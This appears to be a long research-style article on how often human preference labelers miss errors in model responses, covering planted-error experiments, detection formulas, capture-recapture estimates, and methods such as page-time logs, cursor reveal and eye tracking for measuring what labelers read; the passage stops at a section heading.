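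Reviewers look at code for longer when they believe a model wrote it. In the main experiment of *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Other participants saw the same passages without the label, so the code itself couldn't explain any difference. Reviewers spent about 5 extra seconds on a labeled passage of 6 lines that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 extra seconds (60 percent more) on a harder passage of 25 lines. The label made little difference to passages that took only a few seconds to read.

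The researchers nevertheless conclude that reviewers were no more thorough. They reason that people's eyes make shorter jumps when they read more closely, and the jumps stayed at roughly 100 pixels with or without the label. Jump length is a questionable measure of thoroughness, because someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace checks it more carefully without making shorter jumps. But the extra time may not have gone into checking for faults. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 reviewers said they had used the prompt, some to understand the code and others to test whether it did what the prompt asked.

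The researchers had planted faults in all four files, so they could have determined whether the extra time was useful by scoring how many faults each participant found. They did not score this, and they told participants that they would not assess performance.

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* reports a better result. In the study, 28 people checked and repaired faulty code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. The half who knew where the code came from searched more and did better at finding and fixing the faults, but they also found the work more demanding. Each group had only 14 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and part of it may have come from the informed group using Copilot more often for help.

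Labeling text as model-written would help preference labelers little, because they already know that a model wrote both responses. In recordings, they still leave much of the text unread, mostly near the end.

### Short sentences and long files

The experiments on sentences and on code measure different obstacles to finding errors. Each of Staub's sentences fitted on one line, so students had little opportunity to stop before the error, and most misses depended on whether they noticed it when their eyes reached it. Fregnan's reviewers had to review around 250 lines and could run short of time, attention or memory before the end. The table compares how many people missed each error under less and more favorable conditions.

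| Error | Less favorable condition | Missed | More favorable condition | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated "the" | All readers | 54% | Looked at both copies | 34% |
| Missing "the" | All readers | 33% | Looked at the words on both sides | 29% |
| Repeated noun | All readers | 10% | Looked at both copies | 8% |
| Discount rule | File came last | 64% | File came first | 39% |
| Missing "break" | File came last | 57% | File came first | 48% |

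The better condition removed less than half of the misses in every row, and the last three rows involve either a small difference or few people. Looking at both copies of a word is a direct measure of inspection, but moving a file to the top of the list could make reviewers more likely to look at a defect, more alert when they look, or both.

A labeler is less likely to tire while reading a 140-word response than a reviewer is while reading five files of code. But the labeler also has less reason to finish, since the first half of each response may be enough to choose a winner. The labeler will probably read the opening lines, but whether they notice an error there depends on the kind of error. If the error is at the end of a long response, the labeler may not read that far, and may miss it even if they do.

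We shouldn't apply the 54 percent figure for the repeated "the" to errors in general. A second "the" is harmless, and readers may overlook it so often partly because it doesn't change the meaning. The discount mistake is a better model for the errors that worry developers, because it would cost customers money and readers can't detect it from any single word.

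## Testing labelers with planted errors

In a code review experiment, Fregnan and colleagues put unannounced defects in randomly assigned positions. A researcher could plant errors in pairs of model responses the same way, and also record where each labeler looked, to measure how often preference labelers miss errors they never looked at.

### Preparing the responses

The researcher needs two copies of a response that differ only in the error. In the chicken recipe, the flawed copy says 145°F, and the correct copy, or clean twin, says 165°F. The researcher randomly assigns each labeler to compare either the flawed copy or the clean twin with Response B. Any consistent difference in how the two groups read or choose must then come from the error.

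The position of the error should vary too. The sentence about the thermometer could go in an opening summary, between two steps in the middle, or at the end, with a matching error-free version for each position. Each labeler should see only one of these six versions, since anyone who saw two might notice the change. Staub and colleagues did the same with their sentences about the swing. They wrote four versions of each of 36 sentences, and every student read nine sentences of each kind without seeing any sentence twice.

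The planted errors should include wrong words, wrong numbers, contradictions and false claims, some trivial and some dangerous. People who already know about an error can rate how serious it is. For *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in model responses, annotators highlighted each error, explained it, and rated its severity as high, medium or low.

Errors that a researcher invents may be too easy to find. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) cite an argument by Musa and colleagues that defects planted in software are much easier to find than natural ones. Briand's team used documents containing mistakes that developers had made and experimenters had put back. A researcher studying labelers could likewise collect responses containing errors that models have made, then correct those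 errors to produce the error-free versions.

Someone has to find those natural errors first, and people checking a response can miss them just as labelers do. *JuICE* therefore also used two language models to mark errors in the responses that human annotators checked. A suspected error entered the dataset only if every person who checked it agreed it was wrong. This rule keeps out false alarms, but it probably also excludes errors that only a specialist would recognize.

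The correct copy and the copy with the planted error should sound equally confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write some answers cautiously and others authoritatively. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the team found in its own careful check, and the gap was larger for the authoritative answers. If a model rewrites a whole recipe to add an error, the tone may change too, so it is safer to change only the number.

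### Choice first, questions afterward

In each session, a labeler might judge ten pairs, with the sides randomized as in PreferRead, and only the last pair would contain a planted error. An eye tracker or a cursor-controlled window records what the labeler reads. Once the labeler has chosen a response, the researcher asks about errors in four steps:

1. With the text hidden, the labeler says whether anything in either response seemed wrong.
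2. With the text back on the screen, the labeler marks any errors and explains them.
3. The researcher points to the planted error and asks whether it is correct.
4. The researcher reveals the purpose of the study and gives the right temperature.

A labeler who mentions the temperature in step 1 noticed it while choosing, whichever response they chose. One who finds the error only in step 2 could recognize it but either hadn't noticed it while choosing or had forgotten it. One who still thinks 145°F is correct in step 3 didn't know the right temperature.

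Labelers have to choose first because those who expect a question about errors will look for them. Hosking and colleagues avoided this problem by having one group rate overall quality and another mark errors. They also report that annotators are subject to priming, meaning that what people have just seen or been asked affects their later answers. Using separate groups can't show whether the person who chose the flawed recipe had noticed its error, so in this study both answers have to come from the same labeler. Each labeler can take part only once, because after step 1 they know that errors matter.

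A labeler's report that something was wrong isn't enough evidence that they found the planted error. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. Annotators reported more factual errors in these off-topic responses, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request. They had probably formed a low opinion of the response and assumed that it had other faults.

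Fregnan's team counted a defect as found only if the reviewer left a remark near it that clearly described it. The same rule would work for errors planted in recipes. The researcher should also count how many labelers mark the correct temperature, 165°F, as wrong in the version without the planted error, since some people will object to any number when asked to look for mistakes.

### How many misses inspection could prevent

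Let *s* be the chance that a labeler inspects an error, and *d* the chance that a labeler who inspects it detects it. The labeler detects the error only if both happen, so

$$\text{share of errors missed} = 1 - sd$$

Suppose *s* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.6. Of 100 labelers, 70 inspect the temperature and 42 of those notice that it is wrong. The remaining 58 labelers miss it, 30 because they never looked and 28 despite looking. The 30 search misses are therefore 52 percent of all misses.

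A developer might expect to prevent 52 percent of the misses by getting everyone to inspect the error, but full inspection would prevent only 31 percent. The 30 labelers who hadn't looked would now look, but if they noticed the error at the same 60 percent rate, 12 of them would still miss it. Misses would fall from 58 to 40. In general, the share of misses that full inspection prevents is the share of search misses multiplied by *d*:

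$$\text{share of misses prevented} = d \times \frac{1-s}{1-sd}$$

The researcher should calculate *s* and *d* separately for each kind of error, because combining different kinds can make full inspection look more useful than it is. For example, a study might include 100 trials with an obvious error near the start of a response and 100 with a subtle one near the end.

| Error | Trials | Inspected | Detected | Detected if everyone inspected |
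|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, near the start | 100 | 90 | 81 | 90 |
| Subtle, near the end | 100 | 50 | 15 | 30 |
| **Both** | 200 | 140 | 96 | 120 |

Labelers detected 96 of the 140 errors they inspected, or 69 percent. Full inspection would reduce misses from 104 to 80. Applying the 69 percent rate to all 200 trials gives 63 misses, which is too low because most of the errors that labelers hadn't inspected were subtle. Placing every kind of error at the start, middle and end equally often would keep differences in difficulty from looking like an effect of position.

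### Inferring detection from choices

Planted errors can also reveal how many labelers noticed them when there is no gaze record and nobody asks any questions. Suppose labelers choose between the flawed recipe and its clean twin. Let *b* be the rate at which they choose the clean twin if they haven't noticed the error, and *c* the rate if they have. If *D* is the share of labelers who notice, the overall rate *p* at which they choose the clean twin is

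$$p = cD + b(1-D), \quad\text{so}\quad D = \frac{p-b}{c-b}$$

A labeler who sees no difference between the twins has to guess, so *b* is 0.5. If people who notice the error choose the clean twin 90 percent of the time and labelers overall choose it 67 percent of the time, then *D* is 0.17 divided by 0.4, or about 0.42. That matches the earlier example, in which 42 of 100 labelers noticed the temperature. But *D* is the product of *s* and *d*, so we can't tell from choices alone whether 70 percent looked and 60 percent of those noticed, or 42 percent looked and all of them noticed.

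A labeler who sees two nearly identical recipes side by side will start looking for the difference, so comparing each twin with Response B is more realistic. Suppose 30 percent of labelers choose B over the clean recipe and 45 percent choose B over the flawed one. If 70 percent choose B over the flawed recipe when the researcher has pointed out the error, the formula gives (0.45 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30), so about 38 percent noticed the error without help.

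The value of *c* is the hardest to measure. Pointing out an error may make it seem more important than it would to someone who noticed it unaided, in which case the formula underestimates the detection rate. The formula also works poorly for errors that people don't mind. In Hosking's study, factual errors lowered overall quality ratings much less than refusals to answer did. When noticing an error hardly changes the choice, *c* is close to *b*, and a small mistake in measuring either rate produces a large error in *D*.

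Even if *b* and *c* were known exactly, 400 choices between the twins would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. An observed rate of 67 percent would be consistent with a detection rate from about 31 to 54 percent.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) provides data for trying out the formula. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions both correctly and with deliberate mistakes, then edited the answers by hand where necessary. The minor errors were mainly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones included advice to relieve stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practicing "Floga," a combination of yoga and flute-playing.

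In the study, 377 crowdworkers and 20 experts, all with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, chose between answers or declared a tie. Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings gives an expected score, in which a tie counts as half a win. The table shows the expected score of the correct answer against each flawed one, for answers of about 100 words. The detection rates in brackets assume that *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.9.

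| Flawed answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor error | 52% (6%) | 54% (9%) |
| About three minor errors | 58% (21%) | 69% (47%) |
| About three major errors | 59% (23%) | 83% (81%) |

The crowdworkers seem to have missed or ignored errors that were meant to be obvious. Wu and Aji made them wait 20 seconds before answering, but reading two answers of this length takes about twice that long, so many may not have reached every error.

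The detection rates are only illustrations. The correct and flawed answers often gave different advice, so labelers may have preferred one for reasons unrelated to the errors. The ratings also combine results against all 12 kinds of answer in the study, and the experts judged only 200 pairs. For a single minor error, the estimated rate depends almost entirely on *c*. If people who noticed an invented name chose the correct answer only 60 percent of the time, the crowdworkers' detection rate would be 24 percent instead of 6 percent.

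### When noticing an error makes people look longer

A gaze record alone can't show that looking at an error for longer helps people notice it. Students in a study by Staub and colleagues spent more time on sentences when they detected an error, but the researchers gave this result little weight because detecting the error had probably slowed the students down. A labeler who suspects that 145°F is too low will also keep looking at the number or go back to it.

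The same problem affects comparisons between labelers who reach the end of a response and those who don't. People who finish reading may also be more careful or know more about cooking. If 60 percent of them notice the temperature, we can't assume that 60 percent of the others would notice it if they read that far.

To find out, the researcher has to decide at random who sees the error. One way is to divide each response into sections that open when clicked. Half the labelers may choose a response whenever they like, and the other half must open every section first. Suppose the results are as follows.

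| Group | Opened the last section | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Free to stop | 70% | 42% |
| Had to open everything | 100% | 54% |

The requirement led another 30 percent of labelers to open the section and another 12 percent to notice the error. So people who would otherwise have stopped early noticed it 40 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those who would have read on anyway. The share of labelers who missed the error fell from 58 to 46 percent, a 21 percent reduction. If everyone had noticed it at the 60 percent rate, the reduction would have been 31 percent.

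This calculation assumes that the requirement affects only whether labelers open the last section. It would be wrong if the requirement annoyed labelers and made them skim, or made them suspect that the last section contained something important. Some labelers will open a section without reading it, so a gaze or cursor record is still useful.

Researchers can control exposure more tightly by directing labelers to a single sentence. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to false statements by users, did this to spare annotators from labeling entire responses. It showed them selected lines in shuffled order, each with the rest of the response grayed out but still readable. A researcher could use this display to direct some labelers to the sentence about the thermometer and others to a harmless sentence from the same recipe.

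Highlighting a sentence draws labelers' attention to it, so more of them will detect the error than in ordinary reading. The result is best treated as an upper limit on *d*. If only 30 percent notice the wrong temperature when it is in the one sentence in black type, getting labelers to read to the end can't help many more of them notice it.

### Keeping the errors rare and the labelers unsuspecting

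If half the pairs contain a planted error, labelers will find a larger share of the errors than they would in ordinary work, because people miss targets more often when targets are rare. In an experiment that Brunyé and colleagues cite, detection fell from about 93 to 70 percent when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. Planting an error in only one of every ten pairs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if errors are even rarer in real responses.

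With one planted error per person, the study would need about 390 labelers for each position to have an 80 percent chance of confirming that detection falls from 50 percent at the start of a response to 40 percent at the end. Three positions and a group with clean twins would take about 1,600 labelers. Paying each of them three dollars for ten pairs, as de Langis and colleagues did, would cost less than $5,000. Testing each kind of error separately would cost several times as much.

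A pilot can show whether the errors are too easy or too hard. If nobody recognizes an error even when the researcher points to it, the researcher can't use it to learn how people read. Fregnan and colleagues ran four pilot rounds with 15 people in total and left those results out of the final analysis.

Very obvious errors can still help a researcher without an eye tracker estimate how many labelers read each part of a response. An oven temperature of 4,250°F, for example, has a *d* close to 1, so almost every miss is a search miss. The researcher could place this error at the start, middle or end and compare how often labelers miss it. The results wouldn't show how many of the labelers who read a part would notice a more plausible wrong number.

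Labelers may read more carefully if they suspect a test. Fregnan's team left the purpose of the experiment out of the invitation. Researchers recruiting labelers should do the same and let each person take part only once. But labelers have to consent to having their gaze or cursor recorded, and that may change how they read. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that reading through a moving window is less natural and may make the task more demanding.

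A second group of labelers could judge the same pairs in an ordinary interface with no recording. If they choose the flawed recipe more often than the recorded group does, the recording has probably made people read more carefully. The formula for inferring detection from choices can then estimate the size of this effect.

### Estimating the total from two labelers' finds

When labelers mark errors after choosing, they will also mark some that nobody planted. If two labelers mark the same responses, the overlap between their finds gives an estimate of how many natural errors there are. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, credits the mathematician George Pólya with suggesting this in 1975:

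$$\text{total errors} \approx \frac{\text{first labeler's finds} \times \text{second labeler's finds}}{\text{finds they share}}$$

If the second labeler finds half of the errors that the first one found, the second has probably found about half of all the errors. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

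The estimate is too low when both labelers skip the same text. Suppose a set of responses contains 100 errors, 40 of them in final paragraphs that neither labeler reads. Each labeler finds 30 of the other 60, including 15 that both find. The formula gives an estimated total of 30 × 30 / 15, or 60 errors. Together the labelers have found 45, so the estimate implies that 15 remain, when the actual number is 55.

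Klazar proves that the formula becomes accurate as the number of errors grows, but only for two idealized proofreaders. Each attends to any given position in the text with a fixed probability, regardless of what happens at other positions or what the other proofreader does. Preference labelers don't read this way, because someone who skips one sentence near the end will probably skip the next, and other labelers tend to skip the same part. A larger sample doesn't correct the estimate, which would settle near 6,000 for 10,000 errors distributed in the same way.

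The estimate can also be too low when both labelers read everything, because they tend to find the same easy errors. If each labeler finds 80 percent of 50 obvious errors and 20 percent of 50 subtle ones, each finds 50 errors, and about 34 of those are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 74 errors instead of the true 100. In *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, Tierney (1983) warns that assuming all misprints are equally easy to find can be extremely misleading. In Tierney's examples with four rounds of proofreading, the true number of remaining errors was at least 2.5 times the estimate, and in one plausible case 22 times.

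Software engineers have tested overlap estimates more thoroughly than anyone working with preference data. They began using these estimates for inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Briand and colleagues applied several versions of the estimate to data from NASA software professionals who had each checked documents of 16 to 27 pages with 15 to 29 known defects. They combined the individual results into imaginary teams of different sizes and compared each estimate with the true number of defects.

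Most of the estimates were too low. No version was reliable with fewer than four readers, and with three, the best version's estimates were typically 27 percent too low. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Even that version can't count errors in passages that nobody reads, because those errors don't affect what any reader finds. Walia and Carver argue in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (2008) that estimates that succeed on known defects also need testing on natural ones.

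A researcher can correct for shared skipping by ensuring that at least one of the two sets of finds covers the whole text evenly. The table shows three ways to do this, each starting from the same 100 errors and a labeler who finds 30 of them.

| Labeler's 30 finds compared with | Size of second set | Shared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labeler who skips the same 40% | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| A labeler who reads a different, random 60% | 30 | 9 | 100 |
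| A language model that checks everything and finds half | 50 | 15 | 100 |
| 20 errors planted evenly through the text | 20 | 6 planted errors found | 100 |

In the second row, the researcher assigns sections to each labeler at random, so what one labeler skips is unrelated to what the other skips. The estimate is right on average, but with only nine shared finds it could easily be off by 20 or more. Labelers who see only some sections will also miss contradictions between distant sentences.

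The model in the third row covers the final paragraphs, so it corrects for skipping. The estimate will still be too low if the model and the labeler find the same errors easy to spot, which seems likely for obvious slips.

The method in the last row goes back to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting defects in software before testing it. If a labeler finds 6 of the 20 planted errors, or 30 percent, the 30 natural errors they found are probably about 30 percent of the total, which gives an estimate of 100. This works only if planted and natural errors are equally hard to find. If the planted errors are easier and the labeler finds 10 of them, the estimate falls to 60, which is also the wrong estimate we get when two labelers skip the same paragraphs.

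## Choosing measures of inspection for routine labeling

A developer who buys labels every day can't run an experiment on every pair, but the labeling software can log which text was on the screen and for how long. This is probably the most useful record that is easy to collect. It can't show that anyone read the text, so the developer also needs to plant occasional errors and check whether labelers who kept the text on screen long enough to read it catch them.

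| Measure | What it can prove | What it can't prove | Cost | How labelers could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per word | The labeler was too fast to have read everything | Which part they skipped, or that a slow labeler read at all | Almost nothing | Leave the page open |
| Scrolling and screen exposure | Some text never appeared | The labeler read what did appear | Low | Scroll to the end and wait |
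| Cursor-revealed text | A passage came into clear view | The labeler took it in | Cheap software, but slower reading | Sweep the cursor over every line, or have a script do it |
| Webcam gaze | Roughly which part of the screen the labeler faced | Which line or word they read | Calibration, unusable recordings, loss of privacy | Stare at the text without reading |
| Laboratory eye tracking | Which word the eyes rested on | The labeler noticed what was wrong with it | High, so usually only a few dozen people | Read more carefully than usual while being watched |
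| Question about a late passage | The labeler can say what the passage contains | They read it before choosing | Someone has to write each question | Search the text for the answer |
| Marked passage with a reason | The labeler noticed that passage | Anything about unmarked text | Extra time on every pair | Mark the opening and give a stock reason |
| Hit rate on planted errors | How often labelers report errors of that kind | Why they missed the others | Writing and testing the errors | Learn to recognize the planted pairs, or report errors everywhere |

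### Time on the page

Suppose a labeler chooses between two responses totaling 600 words after 40 seconds. To read every word, the labeler would have to read 900 words a minute. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. At the average speed, reading both responses would take two and a half minutes, and in 40 seconds the labeler could read about 159 words, or roughly a quarter of the text.

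A developer who flags 600-word pairs labeled in under 72 seconds will rarely flag someone who read everything. Reading a pair in that time requires a speed of 500 words a minute, which the psychologist Tinker, quoted by Brysbaert, considered very fast even for easy material. A flagged labeler may still have chosen sensibly, for instance because one response misunderstood the question in its first line, so the developer should look at the pair before rejecting the label.

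A long time proves much less. A labeler who took 150 seconds may have read both responses or spent two minutes on the phone.

People also need more time to look for mistakes. Brysbaert describes old reading tests in which students had to find the word that spoiled each short paragraph, such as "flower" in a paragraph about a person who goes downtown to buy shoes and then regrets forgetting to visit the flower store. Students read easy paragraphs at about 309 words a minute. With harder paragraphs, they read 212 words a minute on one test and 130 to 154 on another. Tinker objected to the harder tests because the spoiling words seemed too difficult to notice in normal reading, so students had to trade speed for accuracy. A labeler who has to notice a wrong temperature faces the same trade-off. At 130 to 212 words a minute, the 600-word pair would take between 2.8 and 4.6 minutes.

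A time limit can make complete reading impossible. If a labeling company allows two minutes for the 600-word pair and an 84-word prompt, labelers would have to read 342 words a minute to finish, which is faster than most adults read. Someone who reads 175 words a minute would need almost four minutes just to read the text, before thinking about it or looking up the right temperature for poultry. Labelers working in a second language would need longer. A developer who finds many search misses should check the time limit before concluding that the labelers are careless.

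Minimum times are easier to satisfy than they look. Chang and colleagues required workers to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and ask at least three questions. That comes to 30 seconds per question, enough to read about 120 words if typing took no time. Many of Wu and Aji's crowdworkers still seemed to miss or ignore serious errors after a compulsory 20-second wait.

### What was on the screen

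Text that never appeared on the screen was not inspected, but text that did appear may not have been read. If the log shows that a labeler never scrolled to the last paragraph of the chicken recipe, the missed temperature is a search miss, and the developer doesn't need an eye tracker to know it. If the paragraph was on the screen for ten seconds, the labeler may have read it, read something above it, or looked out of the window. (The certain half of this rule has one loophole, since a labeler can copy the whole response and read it in another program. The software should log copying too.)

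The developer can learn more by combining exposure with reading speed. If a passage of *n* words was on the screen for *t* seconds, and the labeler can read at most *r* words a second, then

$$\text{words read} \le \min(n,\ r t)$$

Suppose the last paragraph has 50 words and was visible for 4 seconds. A labeler who reads 300 words a minute, or 5 words a second, read at most 20 of them. The true number could be much lower, because other paragraphs were probably on the screen at the same time.

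This kind of record costs little to collect. Kirsh and Joy (2020) describe scrolling, cursor movements and clicks as common stand-ins for attention on websites, and count at least 15 commercial services that track visitors' mouse activity. However, exposure is informative only when the text doesn't fit on one screen. Two 140-word responses may both fit, and then the log is the same whether the labeler read every word or none. The developer could show fewer lines at a time, but that would change the task.

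### Revealing text with the cursor

Blurring the text except around the cursor makes it possible to record where labelers look even when they don't need to scroll. *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (Wilcox, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on passages that already had eye-tracking recordings. The time that people's cursors spent on each word correlated well with the time that other readers' eyes had spent on it. The correlation was higher than for self-paced reading, an older method in which people press a key to see the next word.

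This validation shows that, on average, the cursor stays longer on words that readers look at longer. It doesn't show that a particular labeler's cursor was on "145" when their eyes were, which a developer would need to know to classify a single miss.

Wilcox and colleagues also found that people sometimes stop the cursor on individual words, much as the eyes do, and sometimes sweep it along the line at a steady pace, slowing down where the text is difficult. Software that ignores short visits can miss words read by steady sweeping. At 238 words a minute and six characters a word, counting the space, the cursor spends about 42 milliseconds on each character. It therefore spends about 126 milliseconds on a three-letter word, less than the 160-millisecond minimum in PreferRead. The software would count the "not" in "do not rinse the chicken" as uncovered even if the labeler had read it.

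The minimum of 160 milliseconds per word also makes cheating by hand less attractive. Moving the cursor over all 142 words of a response at that pace takes 23 seconds, only about 13 seconds less than reading it properly. A labeler who writes a script to move the cursor saves all of that time, so the developer should look for movements that are too regular to be human.

The blur probably slows people down, though it's hard to say by how much. The PreferRead labelers spent 315 milliseconds per word when they agreed with each other and 338 when they didn't. That is 25 to 34 percent longer than Brysbaert's readers took on average, but those readers didn't have to judge anything. A developer could measure the blur's effect by giving half the labelers clear text and comparing their times. In a survey after the pilot study by de Langis and colleagues, 20 of 68 people commented on the cursor method.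 Seven disliked it because it slowed their reading, and eight liked it, some because they felt more focused.

### Webcams and laboratory trackers

Webcam eye tracking doesn't obscure the text, but its errors can span several lines. Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested a tracker made by their own company, Chiasm, on 505 people at home. The estimated gaze was off by an average of 2.39 centimeters immediately after calibration, 3.18 centimeters when people looked at a new set of dots, and 3.77 centimeters after a three-minute game that encouraged them to move their heads. With lines 6 millimeters apart, an error of 3.18 centimeters spans about five lines if it is all vertical, and nearly four if it is equally vertical and horizontal.

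WebGazer, the free tracker that Chang and colleagues used, had an average error of 4.51 centimeters, against 2.18 for Chiasm, in a comparison between two groups of 101 people. Belopolsky and Perdreau have a commercial interest in that result, but WebGazer's own developers reported a similar error of 4.17 degrees, or about 4.4 centimeters at a normal viewing distance.

An inaccurate eye tracker can also make careful readers seem to skip more words than they did. In *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* (2026), Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues recorded 42 people with a webcam and a laboratory tracker at the same time. The laboratory tracker showed them skipping 18 to 22 percent of the target words, while the webcam showed 53 to 54 percent. They answered 96 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, but a developer with only the webcam data might have concluded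 that they left half the text unread.

The webcam performed badly even with 60-point type, which spread a sentence of about 12 words over three or four lines of a large monitor. A 142-word response in that format would fill a dozen screens. The webcam came closer to the laboratory tracker on a laptop showing only two lines of text, one at the top of the screen and one near the bottom. There it recorded skipping rates of 22 to 25 percent, compared with the tracker's 14 to 17 percent.

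Webcam gaze data are more trustworthy when averaged over many readers. Serrano-Carot and colleagues detected that readers looked longer at rare words than at common ones, even when people took part at home. A developer could therefore use webcams to check whether labelers as a group spend less time on the lower half of a response, but the data aren't good enough to determine whether a particular labeler looked at a particular number.

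A laboratory eye tracker is accurate enough to show roughly which word a labeler is looking at. Its error is about half a degree, which Serrano-Carot and colleagues calculate as 1.4 letters in 20-point type, compared with more than 12 letters for the webcam tracker WebGazer. But laboratory tracking reaches fewer people. *Sociotechnical imaginaries of autonomous vehicles* used both methods in one project, with 16 people in the laboratory and 1,276 online.

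Software also has to match the gaze to the text. Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues (2007), in *Exploiting Eye Movements for Evaluating Reviewer's Performance in Software Review*, built a system that recalculates which line the reader is looking at after each scroll or window resize. It counts only places where the eyes stay for a while, because a reader whose eyes pass over a line may not be reading it.

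A developer can't track every labeler this way, but could bring in 30 of them and keep the ordinary exposure log running during the session. That would show how much of a paragraph people typically read when it is on the screen for ten seconds. The developer could then interpret everyone else's logs with more confidence.

### Asking labelers where they looked

Asking labelers whether they read to the end would be much cheaper, but people remember their own eye movements poorly. In *You think you know where you looked?* (Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe, 2016), people who clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked were no more accurate than when they guessed where a stranger had looked. Apparently, they worked out which places were worth looking at and assumed they had looked there.

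In *Even if I showed you where you looked*, Kok, Aizenman and colleagues (2017) tried to improve people's memory of their own eye movements. Seventeen people searched crowded "Where's Waldo" pictures for three seconds and then clicked on the places they thought they had looked at. The clicks overlapped with the true places by 26 percent, where chance was 21 percent and the best possible score was 66. In half the trials, a spotlight followed people's eyes and dimmed the rest of the picture so they could see where they were looking, but the overlap rose only to 28 percent.

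People may instead report what they remember of the content. In an experiment by Clarke, Mahon and colleagues (*People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements*), people viewed a scene, named some objects in it, and then said whether they had looked directly at particular objects. Their answers depended mainly on whether they had named the object, rather than on whether they had looked at it. A labeler who remembers that the recipe mentioned a thermometer might likewise say they had read the sentence about it.

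Some evidence points the other way. In *Where have eye been?*, Foulsham and Kingstone (2013) found that people could tell a map of their own fixations from random locations, or from fixations on a different picture. They did much worse when the other map showed someone else's fixations on the same picture. Clarke and colleagues report that people were right 55 percent of the time in that comparison, where guessing would give 50 percent.

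All these experiments used pictures. Text has an order, so a labeler who gave up at step 5 probably knows it, but one who is paid to read carefully has a reason not to admit it. Labelers are much less likely to know whether they looked at the number in step 4.

### Questions and marked passages

Labelers who haven't read a response will find it harder to fake an answer to a question about its content. de Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of a response, such as where the cook should put the thermometer. The software should hide the response before asking, or labelers will search it for the answer. The answer should also be one that people can't guess from experience.

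Some labelers who don't know the answer will guess it correctly. If a question has four options, a share *k* of labelers know the answer, and the rest guess at random, the share who answer correctly is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. When 70 percent are correct, only about 60 percent knew. Labelers may also forget a sentence they read, which lowers the share who answer correctly. A wrong answer from one labeler is therefore weak evidence that they skipped the sentence. A drop from 90 percent correct on early passages to 60 percent on late ones would be a good sign that labelers stopped reading before the end, provided the questions are equally hard.

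Labelers can also mark the passage that decided their choice and explain why it mattered. These marks are good evidence of what labelers noticed. If someone marks "145°F" and writes that it is too low for chicken, the developer knows that they saw the error and understood it. But a labeler who marks the friendly opening may have read the rest and found it less important, so marks are almost no evidence of what labelers skipped. Stock reasons such as "clearer and more detailed" fit nearly any response, so the developer should ask for a reason that cites something specific in the text.

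### Setting thresholds by what labelers catch

A developer who logs exposure has to decide how much is enough. Agreement between labelers is a tempting guide because it costs nothing extra, but it doesn't track coverage in PreferRead. It could even push the threshold in the wrong direction. Labelers who disagreed had read more slowly than those who agreed, so a developer who tuned the rules to maximize agreement might end up favoring fast readers. (People who went back to a response did agree more often, but those who went back and forth between the two responses agreed less.)

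Planted errors are a better guide. Suppose 500 labelers each compare two responses, one of which has an obvious planted error in its 40-word last paragraph, and the developer sorts the labelers by how long that paragraph was on the screen.

| Last paragraph on screen | Labelers | Reported the error |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 0 (0%) |
| Under 4 seconds | 80 | 12 (15%) |
| 4 to 8 seconds | 120 | 60 (50%) |
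| 8 to 15 seconds | 160 | 120 (75%) |
| Over 15 seconds | 80 | 61 (76%) |

Detection stops improving after labelers spend about 8 seconds on a 40-word paragraph, which is how long it takes to read at 300 words a minute. Labelers who spent less time than that caught 28 percent of the errors, while those who spent more caught 75 percent. The developer could reasonably treat 8 seconds as the minimum for a paragraph of this length. Some labelers may have spent longer because they had already noticed the error, so the developer should confirm the threshold by randomly varying how long labelers see the paragraph.

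The viewing-time threshold depends on the error. If the paragraph contained the wrong temperature, detection might stay near 20 percent however long labelers looked, because most of them don't know the right temperature. A developer who saw that pattern would have no reason to require longer viewing.

Airport security routinely tests screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. A labeling operation could similarly plant errors in some responses and give labelers an optional button on every pair for reporting errors. It would need the button because a labeler can notice a wrong temperature in a recipe and still prefer that recipe. The developer should keep the planted pairs out of the training data, since labelers will sometimes choose the flawed response.

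Hit rates are more reliable for groups than for individuals. If one pair in 50 contains a planted error, a labeler sees 20 planted errors in 1,000 pairs. A labeler who reports 10 of them could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent, which is too uncertain to justify firing anyone. With 100 labelers who each see 20 errors, the developer would get a good estimate of the overall hit rate.

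### When labelers work to the measure

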